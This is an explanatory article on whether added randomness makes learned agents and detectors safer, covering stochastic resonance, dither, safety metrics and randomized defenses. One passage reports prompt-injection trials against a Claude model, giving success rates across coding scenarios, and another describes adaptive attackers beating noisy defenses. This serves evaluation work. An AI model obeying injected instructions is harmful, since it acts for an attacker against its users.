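# When added randomness makes learned agents safer, and when it only appears to

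## What does it mean to add noise to an agent, and what counts as safer?

Noise is unpredictable variation in a quantity that someone wants to measure, transmit or control, such as hiss on a telephone line or flicker in a sensor reading. Engineers mostly try to remove it, but sometimes they add it on purpose. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) traces one such practice to 1962, when Roberts showed that adding random values to an image before coarse rounding can bring the rounded image closer to the original. A related effect in physics is stochastic resonance, in which a system handles a weak signal best at some noise level above zero. Roberto Benzi introduced the term in 1980 for a proposed explanation of the timing of the ice ages (McDonnell and Abbott, *What Is Stochastic Resonance?*, 2009).

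Machine learning uses added randomness in several ways. Some image classifiers take a vote over many noisy copies of a picture. Some robots are rewarded during training for keeping their movements varied, and language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates. Some researchers have credited such randomness with making systems safer or harder to attack, but others later tested some of the same systems and found that it contributed little. To judge between these findings, we need to know what the noise does inside the system and which kind of safety is being claimed.

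An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, computes and acts. For example, a robot might carry parcels along a landing that ends in a staircase. Several times a second, a sensor measures the distance to the top step, a program turns the measurement into a speed, and the motors turn the wheels. The loop then repeats from the robot's new position. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action for each observation. A deterministic policy always picks the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy picks an action at random according to a set of probabilities.

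Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in symbols in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated tasks for testing robots and other agents. At time t the world is in a true state s. The agent receives a possibly distorted version of it, s̃, and draws an action a from its policy π(· | s̃). The motors may distort the action into ã. The world then moves to a new state that depends on ã and the true s, whatever the sensor reported. If a robot's sensor reads two metres when a step down is half a metre away, the robot will still fall after half a metre.

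In October 2026 a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn on a red light, and up to nine bus passengers were hurt when their driver braked, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The operator blamed the error on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. It rerouted its robots while it investigated. If that explanation is right, the same software might well make the same error at that junction on another dark evening. A repeatable error like this is a bias, and added noise affects it quite differently from an error that already varies.

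### Where noise enters, and when

Noise can enter the robot's perception, its computation or its action. In perception, a random value is added to the distance reading before the policy uses it. In computation, random values are added within the program itself, for instance to a neural network's weights or inner layers, or the policy draws its action at random. In action, the wheels turn at a slightly different speed from the one the program set. Gu and colleagues also vary the world, for example by changing the wind or the robot's mass, but that noise is outside the agent.

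Experimenters usually add Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and report its standard deviation σ as the noise level. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests perception noise by adding Gaussian values to a trained policy's observations. To test action noise, it lets the policy choose an action from the clean observation, adds noise to that action, and clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. *RobustVLA* (2025), which studies robots that follow spoken or written instructions, groups action disturbances by physical cause: Gaussian and uniform noise represent imprecise sensing and movement, sudden spikes and flips represent unexpected shocks, and a constant offset, again a bias, represents worn motors.

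When noise is added matters as much as where it is added. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates a training stage, in which a model learns, from a deployment stage, in which the finished model meets new data. Noise during training changes which policy the robot learns, while noise during deployment changes what the finished policy does. A robot can have either without the other, and if an experiment adds both at once, we can't tell which made the difference. Training with noise also doesn't always prepare an agent to handle it later. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment on cart-pole, a simulated task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. Agents trained with noisy observations did worse than agents trained without them at every noise level in the later test.

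### Why a linear system gains nothing

Suppose the robot's true distance from the step is x, and its policy chooses the speed f(x). With noise on the distance reading, the speed varies from moment to moment. The natural summary is the average speed, E[f(x + noise)], where E is the mean over all possible noise values, weighted by their probabilities.

A linear policy has the form f(x) = ax + b. Its average response is ax + b + a·E[noise]. If the noise has zero mean, the last term vanishes, leaving f(x), the speed without noise. The variance of the speed rises from zero to a²σ². McDonnell and Abbott write, "Noise cannot be beneficial in a linear system." Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second is half its distance from the step in metres. Two metres away, it moves at 1.0 metre per second. If the reading is 0.4 metres too long or too short with equal probability, the robot moves at 1.2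 or 0.8. The mean is still 1.0, so the noise has only made the speed less steady.

The rule applies to the whole chain from reading to harm, and harm is rarely linear. If the damage in a collision grows with the square of the speed, then speeds of 1.2 and 0.8 do damage in proportion to 1.44 and 0.64, which average 1.04. That is 4% more damage than at a steady speed of 1, even though the policy is linear and the average speed is the same. For any smooth curve and small noise, the average response is roughly f(x) + ½σ²f″(x), where f″ measures how the curve bends. Noise therefore increases average harm where the harm curve bends upward and reduces it where the curve bends downward, as it does when damage levels off.

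Larger effects come from jumps, such as thresholds, where this approximation fails. Suppose a drop detector sounds an alarm when its signal exceeds 1.0, and the signal is 0.8 at a staircase and 0.2 on level floor. Without noise, the alarm never sounds. If noise adds or subtracts 0.3 with equal probability, the alarm sounds on half of the readings at the stairs and on none along the floor.

Adding noise can also help when a sensor rounds its readings. A sensor that rounds to whole metres reports a distance of 1.3 metres as 1, and a thousand repeated readings still average 1. If noise spread evenly between −0.5 and +0.5 metres is added before the rounding, the sensor reports 1 on 70% of readings and 2 on 30%, which averages 1.3. This helps only a robot that averages its readings. Single readings become less reliable, because the error was always 0.3 metres and is now 0.7 metres on 30% of readings.

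At the edge of the staircase, harm jumps from nothing to a fall. A robot that aims to stop 10 centimetres short of the edge, and does so exactly, never falls. If Gaussian noise with σ = 10 centimetres is added to its stopping position, it falls about 16% of the time. Now suppose faulty calibration makes the robot aim 10 centimetres beyond the edge. It falls every time without noise, but only 84% of the time with the same noise. In both cases the noise leaves the average stopping point unchanged but spreads the outcomes across the edge, which makes the badly aimed robot safer and the well-aimed one less safe.

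### Four measures of safety

Average harm is the mean damage per attempt over the situations the agent meets. Worst-case harm is the damage in the least favourable situation that could arise. For a stochastic agent, this is usually an average over the agent's own random draws in that situation, because a single unlucky draw can make almost any noisy robot look terrible. The chance of failure on one attempt measures how often something goes wrong, regardless of the size of the damage, so it can rise while average harm falls. For example, jitter in a robot's wheels might reduce €5,000 falls from one trip in 100 to one in 200 but add a €50 scrape on one trip in five. Average harm would drop from €50 to €35 per trip, while the chance of some damage would rise from 1% to 20.5%.

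Another measure of safety is the chance of at least one failure in N attempts. If each attempt fails independently with probability p, all N succeed with probability (1 − p)^N, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a 1% failure rate per attempt, the chance of at least one failure in 100 attempts is about 63%.

The measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a robot makes deliveries in one of ten buildings, picked at random. One of the ten has a glass balustrade that the robot misreads every time when it runs without noise, so it falls on every delivery there and never falls in the other nine. A noisy version of the robot falls on 5% of deliveries in every building. Each fall costs €2,000.

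| Measure | Noise-free robot | Noisy robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm per delivery | €200 | €100 |
| Worst-case harm per delivery (worst building) | €2,000 | €100 |
| Chance of a fall on one delivery | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of at least one fall in 20 deliveries | 10% | 64% |

The noisy robot does better on every measure except the last, the chance of at least one fall, where it does worse from the third delivery on. Whether the noise-free robot falls depends only on which building it gets, so further deliveries don't raise its chance of a fall. The noisy robot is still better for a company that pays for broken robots, which can expect one fall in 20 deliveries instead of two. The last row matters most when a single failure does all the damage, as when an attacker needs to get through only once. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski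 and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about classifiers, comparing each randomized defense with a derandomized version, the same system with its random draws fixed once.

Because of such differences, evaluators of language-model agents have begun to report repeated trials. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a security test, reports the share of attacks that succeed and an estimate of the chance that k independent trials all go well. If c of n trials went well, the estimate is the number of ways to pick k trials from the c good ones, divided by the number of ways to pick k from all n. With six good trials out of eight, the estimated chance that two trials both go well is 15/28, or 54%. Scores can differ widely depending on whether an agent must succeed once or every time. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test on banking tasks, one Gemini model had eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. It completed 19 tasks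 at least once, a score of 76%, but completed no task all eight times, a score of zero.

The formula uses a single p for every attempt, which is a simplification that measured attacks don't fit. Anthropic published figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during its work. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5, with its reasoning mode on and no extra detectors, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in 99.6% of scenarios. It did so in only 27 of the 40. Every attempt failed in the other 13, so the success rate in the 27 must have averaged about 4%. Using an average p in the formula therefore overstates how many scenarios have a successful attack, and it understates the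 success rate per attempt in some of them.

Harm that takes several steps needs a different calculation. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers an agent that must pass k milestones within B attempts, with a small probability p of passing each one. If a failure wipes out all progress, the chance of completion is about B·p^k. If progress survives, it is about (Bp)^k/k!. With two milestones, p = 1% and 20 attempts, the chance is about 0.2% in the first case and 2% in the second, even though the success rate on each step is the same.

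### Attackers who change inputs, and attackers who know the defense

Accidents at the staircase result from whatever lighting and dust the robot happens to meet, whereas an attacker chooses the conditions. NIST calls a small change to a deployed system's input that alters its output an evasion attack. For agents, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives the usual formal version, in which the attacker may replace the true state with any other state within a distance ε. The agent chooses its action based on the false state, but the action takes effect in the true one. In this setting, a certificate is a proved bound on how much any change up to size ε can alter the agent's output or performance.

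An adaptive attacker also knows the defense and designs the attack around it. Suppose the robot brakes when its reading falls below 0.5 metres, and the step is 0.4 metres away. An attacker who uses a mirror to add 0.15 metres to the reading keeps the noise-free robot from ever braking, because 0.55 is above the limit. If the robot adds Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 metres to each reading, it still brakes on 31% of readings, so the noise looks like a partial defense. An attacker who knows about the noise can't predict any one draw, but can use a larger shift. A shift of 0.3 metres, if the mirror can manage it, leaves the robot braking on 2.3% of readings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore tells evaluators to build attacks that work across many random draws. It also recommends fixing the randomness and running the attack again. If the attack still fails, it is probably broken,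 and its failure against the noisy system is no evidence that the noise helps.

### Real benefits and artifacts

Noise has a real benefit if the noisy agent does less harm, under the conditions in which it will be used, than the best available noise-free agent of equal ability. An apparent reduction in harm is an artifact if it comes from a weak baseline, a weak attack, lost ability or the way harm was measured.

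By this standard, the drop detector's improvement is an artifact of a threshold that was set too high. Without any noise, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 makes the alarm sound on every reading at the stairs and on none along the floor. Chen and colleagues, as summarized by Abdolazimi and colleagues, proved more generally that when the aim is to minimize the probability of error, the best "noise" to add is a constant, which just adjusts the detector. When the aim is to catch as many signals as possible under a cap on false alarms, the best addition can be a random mixture of two constants, so randomness can sometimes help more than a constant adjustment.

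There is a long dispute behind the word "available" in the definition. The biologist Tougaard argued that stochastic resonance improves detection only in a badly set up detector. McDonnell and Abbott agree that noise helps only when a system is suboptimal in some way, but reply that the ideal noise-free design may be too complex to build or too fragile once conditions change. That seems right, so anyone who claims the benefit has to name the constraint that rules out the better noise-free design. For the drop detector, the constraint might be a threshold fixed in a chip that nobody can replace. In that case, the next thing to try would be adding a constant offset to the signal.

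Noise often makes an agent do less, which can look like added safety if the comparison doesn't hold ability equal. Suppose a robot already commands full speed, 1 on its scale, and noise adds +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability before the command is clipped to the permitted range. The wheels receive 1 or 0.8, an average of 0.9, so the noise slows the robot by a tenth, as a speed limit could. Or suppose noise makes a robot hesitate so often that it completes 50 deliveries a day instead of 100, and falls once a day instead of twice. Falls per day have halved, but the robot still falls once every 50 deliveries.

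## How can noise help a detector notice a weak signal?

The climate problem behind stochastic resonance was that temperatures changed more than variations in sunlight seemed to explain. In records covering the last 700,000 years, cold and warm periods alternate roughly every 100,000 years, with temperatures about 10 degrees apart. The shape of the Earth's orbit changes over the same period, but this alters the incoming sunlight by only about 0.1%. Benzi (2010) estimates in *Stochastic resonance* that this should move the temperature by about half a degree.

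Benzi, Parisi and colleagues (1982), in *Stochastic resonance in climatic change*, proposed that random fluctuations in the atmosphere and oceans make up the difference. Their model has two stable climates, like two valleys with a ridge between them. The orbit slightly tilts this landscape back and forth, but never enough to roll a ball over the ridge. The weather shakes the ball, and occasionally carries it across. In a rescaled form, the model is

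dX/dt = X − X³ + A·sin(ωt) + √D·η(t)

X stands for temperature, with the cold climate at −1 and the warm one at +1. The first two terms pull X towards the nearer climate, the third is the orbital push (A is about 0.11), and the last is random noise of strength D.

Without noise, X only wobbles slightly around one climate. With noise but no orbital push, the climate switches at irregular times, about once every 50,000 years on average, so no cycle appears. Noise and the orbital push together produce a cycle because the average wait for a jump grows exponentially with the height of the ridge. The ridge's height above a given valley changes by a factor of two over one orbital cycle, and doubling the height roughly squares the wait. A jump is therefore almost certain at one point in the cycle and almost impossible half a cycle later. Benzi and colleagues found regular jumps only when the variance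 of the noise was between 0.14 and 0.22 K² per year. Below that range the climate hardly ever jumps, and above it the climate jumps regardless of the orbit.

Benzi acknowledges that the simple model of the ice ages is flawed because it warms and cools symmetrically, whereas the real record shows sudden warming and slow cooling. The mechanism itself is still well established. According to *New Type of Spectral Nonlinear Resonance Enhances Identification of Weak Signals*, it was first demonstrated experimentally in 1983, in an electronic circuit called a Schmitt trigger.

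### A signal just below the threshold

A simple threshold detector also has two states, alarm and silence, but it has no memory, so there is no waiting time for the noise to match to a cycle. Some physicists therefore deny that the effect in detectors is a resonance. McDonnell and Abbott reply that most researchers now use the term for any benefit of noise in signal processing. The effect in a detector depends on how large the noise is compared with the distance from the signal to the threshold.

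The drop detector again has its threshold at 1 and receives a signal of 0.8 at the stairs, but level floor now gives a signal of 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the alarm sounds at the stairs with probability 1 − Φ(0.2/σ) and on the floor with probability 1 − Φ(1/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell-curve value falls below z. The gap between the two probabilities measures how well a single reading distinguishes stairs from floor. The last column of the table gives the same gap for a detector with its threshold at 0.4.

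| Noise level σ | Alarm at the stairs | False alarm on the floor | Gap (points) | Gap with threshold 0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 2 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2% | 32 | 58 |
| 2 | 46% | 31% | 15 | 16 |

With the threshold at 1, a little noise rarely lifts the signal over it, while a lot of noise sets off the alarm almost as often on the floor as at the stairs. The gap between the two alarm rates is largest at about σ = 0.55, where it is just over 32 percentage points. This pattern, in which the gap grows and then shrinks as noise increases, is characteristic of stochastic resonance.

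Even at σ = 0.5, the detector misses about two-thirds of the steps on a single reading. Repeated readings can make up for much of that. If the robot takes 20 readings, each with fresh noise, and brakes when at least three trigger the alarm, it brakes 98.6% of the time at the stairs and 1.0% of the time on the floor. But at ten readings a second this takes two seconds, and the robot may be rolling towards the step during that time.

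As before, lowering the threshold works better. At 0.4, the detector makes no errors without noise, and any noise only makes it worse.

### The objection that a better detector wouldn't need noise

The last column of the table illustrates Tougaard's objection to stochastic resonance as a design principle. *Stochastic resonance and signal detection in an energy detector* (Tougaard, 2000) models a detector that measures the energy of a sound-like signal and responds when that energy exceeds a criterion. Adding noise made signals below the criterion much easier to detect, but it worked no better than adjusting the criterion. Tougaard also suspected that the range of helpful noise levels might be too narrow to matter to an animal. On this view, finding stochastic resonance in an animal's senses mainly shows that the receptor's sensitivity doesn't match the conditions of the experiment.

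Signal detection theory uses a measure called d′, the distance between the average readings with and without the signal, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. It doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. For the drop detector, d′ is 0.8/σ, which falls from 8 to 1.6 to 0.4 as σ goes from 0.1 to 0.5 to 2. The noise therefore destroys information about the staircase at every value of σ. The gap in the fourth column rises at first only because the badly placed threshold was discarding even more information.

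Ward, Neiman and Moss (2002), in *Stochastic resonance in psychophysics and in animal behavior*, answered with models whose response rises steeply but smoothly instead of jumping at a hard threshold. In some of them, a version of d′ calculated from the output peaks at a noise level above zero. They concluded that the effect is more than a by-product of a bad criterion, but that noise can aid detection only within significant limits. Tougaard (2002), in *Signal detection theory, detectability and stochastic resonance effects*, replied that in model neurons the noise benefit arises when the cell turns its input into spikes, the brief pulses it sends to other cells. Before that stage, detectability falls steadily as noise increases.

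These findings are compatible because one side measured the signal after the nonlinear step and the other measured it before. If a designer can't access the signal before that step, only the output matters, and noise may improve it.

Touch receptors in the sole of the foot are a plausible example of detectors whose threshold nobody can adjust. They become less sensitive with age, and many stop responding to steady pressure, so a constant push can't stand in for a lower threshold. Vibrating insoles supply noise instead. In *Vibrating insoles and balance control in elderly people*, Priplata, Niemi and colleagues (2003) asked 27 young and elderly people to stand quietly on such insoles. The vibration reduced every measure of body sway in the elderly participants and seven of the eight measures in the young ones, although the trial scores only 4 out of 10 for quality in a physiotherapy database,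 partly because the assessors knew who was receiving the vibration. Later results are mixed. IEEE Spectrum's *Vibrating shoes restore balance for seniors* describes less sway, steadier walking and faster times on a stand-up-and-walk test among 12 volunteers over 65. *Effects of vibrating insoles on standing balance in diabetic neuropathy* (2008) found that the insoles helped people with nerve damage only when something distracted them, and didn't help nondisabled people. *The Immediate Effects of Vibrotexture Shoe Insoles on Quiet Standing Balance* found no change in 30 healthy young adults who wore insoles combining vibration with a textured surface. These studies measured sway, walking or mobility, and none used falls as the outcome. A pilot study in older people with diabetes, *A Therapeutic Insole Device for Postural Stability in Older People*, noted falls only as possible adverse reactions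 and had no randomized comparison. Less sway might lead to fewer falls, but these trials can't show that it does.

### Many detectors sharing one signal

Tougaard's objection concerns a single detector. In 1999 Nigel Stocks discovered suprathreshold stochastic resonance, a form of the effect that appears only when several detectors share a signal. *Optimal Stimulus and Noise Distributions for Information Transmission via Suprathreshold Stochastic Resonance* (McDonnell, Stocks and Abbott, 2007) analyses an array of N detectors that have the same threshold and receive the same signal, but with independent noise. The output is the number of detectors that respond.

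Without noise, either all the detectors respond or none do, so a thousand of them give no more information than one. Adding noise makes each detector respond with a probability P(x) that rises smoothly with the signal x. The number of detectors that respond, out of N, then averages N·P(x), so it varies with the size of the signal instead of only showing whether the signal is above the threshold. The noise helps even when the signal is strong enough to cross the threshold unaided, hence the term "suprathreshold".

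Moving the shared threshold can't replace the noise here, because identical noise-free detectors all respond the same way, so their combined output has only two possible values wherever the threshold is set. *Signal estimation and threshold optimization using an array of bithreshold elements* reports that Stocks and Mannella simulated networks of more realistic neurons and found that some noise still helped even after they tuned the threshold to transmit as much information as possible.

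Another noise-free design gives each detector a different threshold. If four detectors have thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a signal of 0.5 triggers two of them and a signal of 0.7 triggers three. Engineers compare the designs by measuring information in bits. One bit answers one yes-or-no question, and ten bits distinguish 1,024 equally likely levels. With well-spread thresholds and no noise, the number of responses from N detectors can carry log₂(N + 1) bits. For a large array of identical noisy detectors, McDonnell and colleagues derive a maximum of about ½·log₂N − 0.40 bits, even when the noise and the signal are perfectly matched. With 1,023 detectors, spread thresholds can therefore carry 10 bits, compared with about 4.6 for identical thresholds with noise and 1 for identical thresholds without noise.

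The noisy array gains because its detectors differ from one another. Suppose an engineer instead gives each detector a fixed random offset, drawn so that the thresholds follow the same distribution as the signal. The count then carries about 9.4 bits on average, close to the 10 bits of the carefully spread array. Drawing new offsets for every reading loses about half of the information.

The best thresholds for a group of detectors depend on how much noise the detectors already have. In *Point singularities and suprathreshold stochastic resonance in optimal coding*, McDonnell, Stocks and colleagues used a computer search to find the best thresholds for 15 detectors with a Gaussian signal and Gaussian noise. Without noise, all 15 thresholds should differ. As the noise grows, the best thresholds merge into fewer clusters, until all 15 equal the signal's average. In very large arrays, the last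 merger happens when the noise's standard deviation is about 0.91 times the signal's.

The researchers take this as proof that stochastic resonance can be optimal, but their search held the noise fixed and varied only the thresholds. It shows that spreading the thresholds doesn't help in a very noisy array, which is useful when building an array from cheap parts or explaining why neurons might resemble each other. It gives no reason to add noise to a quiet array whose thresholds an engineer can spread.

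### The effect in neural networks

Ludwig (2019), in a paper posted online in 2025, looked for stochastic resonance in a small image classifier, a recurrent network with 20 hidden units. The network sorted pictures into eleven classes, one for each handwritten digit and one for "no signal", which it learned from black images. Its accuracy on normal pictures was around 95%. Ludwig then dimmed the test pictures, for example to 20% of their original brightness, without retraining the network, and it put most of the digits in the "no signal" class. Adding noise to the dimmed pictures recovered part of the lost accuracy. Average accuracy across five separately trained networks rose to a peak as the noise increased and then fell, and dimmer pictures needed more noise.

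The curve has the right shape, but the noise was never negative, so it also brightened the picture. That could explain the improvement. Ludwig drew uniform noise from a range between zero and a maximum, and replaced negative Gaussian values with zero, to avoid erasing more of the digit. On a scale where white is 1, uniform noise with a maximum of 0.05 added an average of 0.025 to each pixel, an eighth of the brightest value possible in a picture dimmed to 0.2. Gaussian noise worked best at a slightly higher setting than uniform noise, which also fits this explanation, because clipped Gaussian noise brightens a picture less at equal settings.

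Ludwig did not run a control that added the same constant to every pixel of the dimmed pictures, equal to the mean of the noise (0.025 in this example). If accuracy had recovered just as much with that constant, the randomness would have contributed nothing. Further tests could use noise with a mean of zero and count how often the network mistakes noisy black pictures for digits. The count would help because a network that never answers "no signal" would also recognize more of the dimmed digits.

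When Ludwig removed the "no signal" class, the noise benefit disappeared and accuracy improved. The network could evidently still tell many dimmed digits apart, and its main failure was mistaking dim digits for no signal, much like the drop detector with its threshold set too high. Ludwig points out that a practical classifier needs the extra class because real scenes are often empty. But a designer could keep the class and require stronger evidence before choosing it, or restore the picture's contrast first. Ludwig also gave some networks the same picture several times with fresh noise, and their accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, perhaps because they had never learned to combine noisy views.

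Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, added noise to a network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. They trained small networks to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as sevens and nines, and then binarized them by replacing every weight with +1 or −1 according to its sign. On hard pairs, accuracy fell to roughly chance. Adding a moderate amount of random noise to the weights before binarizing them raised accuracy again. The noise worked best when its size was comparable to the spread of the weights.

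Noise helps because of how binarizing treats the smallest weights. It gives a weight of 0.001 the same influence as a weight of 0.5, so thousands of nearly irrelevant connections start to affect the output. Moderate noise mostly changes the signs of these small weights and leaves the large ones alone. Jankowski and colleagues then improved accuracy without noise by deliberately reversing the signs of some of the smallest weights. Deleting the smallest weights also worked, and at some levels of pruning the binarized network outperformed the original network pruned by the same amount. The noise repaired damage from crude rounding, which dither also addresses, but here pruning can address it directly.

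The closest match to Stocks's arrays is in *Noisy group neurons with synchronous resetting for high-performance spiking neural networks* (Zhai, Kang and colleagues, 2026). In a spiking network, each artificial neuron accumulates its input and sends a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. The researchers replaced each neuron with a group of eight, gave every member its own noise, and passed on the fraction that fired. They compared this design with single neurons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard image collections with 10 and 100 classes.

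| Type of neuron | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single, no noise | 93.94% | 76.54% |
| Single, Gaussian noise | 93.69% | 74.69% |
| Group of eight, Gaussian noise | 95.17% | 78.06% |

Noise made single neurons worse, but the noisy groups did better than single neurons without noise. The theory of suprathreshold resonance predicts this pattern. Zhai and colleagues also found that the information passing through a group peaked at a noise level above zero only when the group had at least two members.

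In a further test, accuracy was 94.5% at a noise level of 0.5 and 91.2% without noise. This is weaker evidence because the network had trained with noise starting at 0.5, and networks can come to depend on the noise they were trained with. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) distinguishes this effect from stochastic resonance.

The groups also had advantages besides noise. A group of eight can send nine values, from 0 to 1 in steps of an eighth, while a single neuron can send only 0 or 1. The group's smoother output also makes training easier, because the training method has to treat each abrupt pulse as a gradual change. Eight noise-free neurons with different thresholds could send the same nine values, but the researchers didn't include such a group in this comparison.

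## How does dither correct coarse rounding and sticking machinery?

Dither is noise or vibration that an engineer adds so that errors from rounding or sticking average out. One example is the sensor that rounds to whole metres but reads 1.3 metres correctly on average, and the same method works for any rounding step Δ. If the true value is 0.3Δ, plain rounding always gives 0. Adding uniform noise between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2 before rounding pushes the value above Δ/2 on 30% of readings, which round to Δ. The rest round to 0, so the average reading is exactly 0.3Δ.

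Dithered readings are accurate on average, but they vary more than plain rounded ones. A single dithered reading has a mean squared error of 0.21Δ², compared with 0.09Δ² for plain rounding. Averaging n dithered readings divides this error by n, so dither becomes more accurate than plain rounding at the third reading. The noise has to be added before rounding, because noise added to a reading already rounded to 0 averages out to 0.

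### Subtracting the noise or leaving it in

*Quantization and Dither* (1992), by Lipshitz, Wannamaker and Vanderkooy, recounts that Roberts also subtracted the same noise from the rounded picture in his 1962 image experiments. Engineers call this subtractive dither. If the true value is 0.3Δ and the noise is 0.4Δ, the sum of 0.7Δ rounds to Δ, and subtracting the noise leaves 0.6Δ. If the noise is 0.1Δ, the sum rounds to 0 and the result is −0.1Δ. The error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −Δ/2 and +Δ/2, whatever the true value, so its variance is Δ²/12.

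Schuchman (1964), in *Dither Signals and Their Effect on Quantization Noise*, worked out which kinds of noise have this property. For noise v, the condition is

E[exp(2πi·k·v/Δ)] = 0 for every whole number k except 0.

The condition holds exactly when the noise values, wrapped around a circle whose circumference is one step, cover the circle evenly. Uniform noise one, two or three steps wide does this. With uniform noise only half a step wide, an input of 0.3Δ rounds up to Δ on 10% of readings, so the average reading is 0.1Δ. With noise one and a half steps wide, the average is 0.37Δ, so more noise doesn't always make the average more accurate.

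Gaussian noise never meets the condition exactly, but with σ = Δ/2 the average is off by only about 0.2% of a step. Lipshitz and colleagues point out that many analogue signals already contain enough Gaussian noise to act as dither. Adding more noise to such a sensor's signal would mostly add variance.

Subtracting the noise after rounding requires the same noise values that were added before it. *The Application of Dither to the Quantization of Speech Signals* uses pseudo-random noise because a receiver can regenerate it. If someone edits a recording before subtraction, the two copies of the noise no longer match, so audio engineers usually leave the noise in, which is called nonsubtractive dither. Gray and Stockham (1993) suggested that misunderstandings of its theory persisted because later results were less well known than the original ones.

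When the noise is not subtracted after rounding, the average output still equals the input if the dither meets Schuchman's condition, but the error can no longer be fully independent of the signal. With uniform dither, if the input lies a fraction f of the way between two levels, the output has a variance of f(1−f)Δ². The variance is zero when the input is exactly on a level and Δ²/4 when it is halfway between two. In music, this would make the background hiss rise and fall with the signal.

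Triangular dither, the sum of two independent uniform noises, makes the variance of the readings the same for every input. The first noise shifts the input to a random point between two levels, a fraction f of the way up, with all values of f equally likely. Rounding with the second noise then adds a variance of f(1−f)Δ², which averages Δ²/6 over all values of f. The first noise itself has a variance of Δ²/12, so the total is always Δ²/4. At an input of 0.3Δ, the sensor outputs Δ on 32% of readings, 0 on 66% and −Δ on 2%, which gives a mean of 0.3Δ and a variance of 0.25Δ².

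| Method | Mean report at 0.3Δ | Mean squared error at 0 | At 0.3Δ | At 0.5Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0 | 0 | 0.09Δ² | 0.25Δ² |
| Uniform dither, subtracted | 0.3Δ | 0.083Δ² | 0.083Δ² | 0.083Δ² |
| Uniform dither, left in | 0.3Δ | 0 | 0.21Δ² | 0.25Δ² |
| Triangular dither, left in | 0.3Δ | 0.25Δ² | 0.25Δ² | 0.25Δ² |

Lipshitz and colleagues checked these predictions in informal listening tests, using 16-bit sound rounded to 8 bits. Plain rounding distorted the sound. Uniform dither removed the distortion but left noise whose level audibly varied, while triangular dither left a steady hiss. Triangular dither suits a listener who dislikes changing noise, but a robot that only needs an accurate average would do better with uniform dither, whose variance is never larger than that of triangular dither.

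### Joints and valves that stick

A sticking joint doesn't respond to small commands, much as a rounding sensor doesn't respond to small inputs. If a joint needs a torque of 1 newton-metre to start moving and the controller commands 0.3, the joint stays still. If the motor adds an oscillation of amplitude 1, the total torque swings between −0.7 and 1.3. This is enough to overcome the friction in the commanded direction for part of each cycle, but never in the opposite direction, so the joint creeps in the commanded direction.

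*FACTR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this method in small arms that a person moves by hand to steer a larger robot and record demonstrations for it to learn from. When a joint is nearly still, its motor adds a fast oscillating torque, with an amplitude set by the joint's measured static friction. Operators completed more tasks with the new arms, but the arms also had force feedback and gravity compensation, so the result doesn't show how much the vibration contributed. *Parameter tuning method for dither compensation* also chose the vibration based on measured friction, using a displacement sensor to find the maximum static friction inside a pneumatic valve. The vibration significantly reduced the valve's hysteresis, which is the dependence of its position on the direction of the last command.

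The vibration from dither must fade before it reaches the part that does the work. *Low-Level Force-Control of MR-Hydrostatic Actuators* (2022) describes a robot actuator in which one cylinder drives another through fluid. Dither smoothed the sudden pressure changes that friction caused when the arm reversed direction, but it also made the pressure in the first cylinder ripple 150 times a second. The transmission reduced the ripple to a quarter of its size by the second cylinder, doing the averaging that software would do for a sensor.

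The vibration in these arms is periodic, not random, and a theorem explains why it works. In *Averaging of nonsmooth systems using dither*, Iannelli, Johansson and colleagues (2006) studied feedback systems that contain jumps, such as relays, rounding and friction. They proved that a dithered system stays close to a smoothed one, in which the average response replaces the jump. Over any fixed length of time, the gap is at most a constant times the dither's period, so faster dither gives a closer match.

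The theorem requires the dither to pass smoothly through a range of values. A triangular wave does, but a square wave doesn't, because it jumps between two values. If a square wave alternately adds and subtracts 0.4Δ, an input of 0.3Δ rounds to Δ half the time and to 0 otherwise, so the output averages 0.5Δ.

### Oscillations caused by coarse feedback

Rounding inside a feedback loop can also set off a steady oscillation, called a limit cycle. Suppose a robot on a slope slips 0.3 centimetres downhill every tick. During the same tick, its controller pushes it uphill by its displacement at the start of the tick, rounded to whole centimetres with halves rounded up. From 0 the robot slips to 0.3 and then 0.6. On the next tick it slips another 0.3 while the controller pushes it back by 1, so it lands at −0.1. The positions repeat every ten ticks and stay between −0.2 and 0.7 centimetres.

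With uniform dither before the rounding, the pushes come at irregular times. Successive positions are uncorrelated, so the motion has no rhythm that could make a load swing. But the variance of the position doubles. On 15% of ticks the robot is farther downhill than the regular cycle ever took it, and it sometimes reaches 1.2 centimetres. If the staircase starts 1 centimetre away, dither makes a previously safe robot unsafe.

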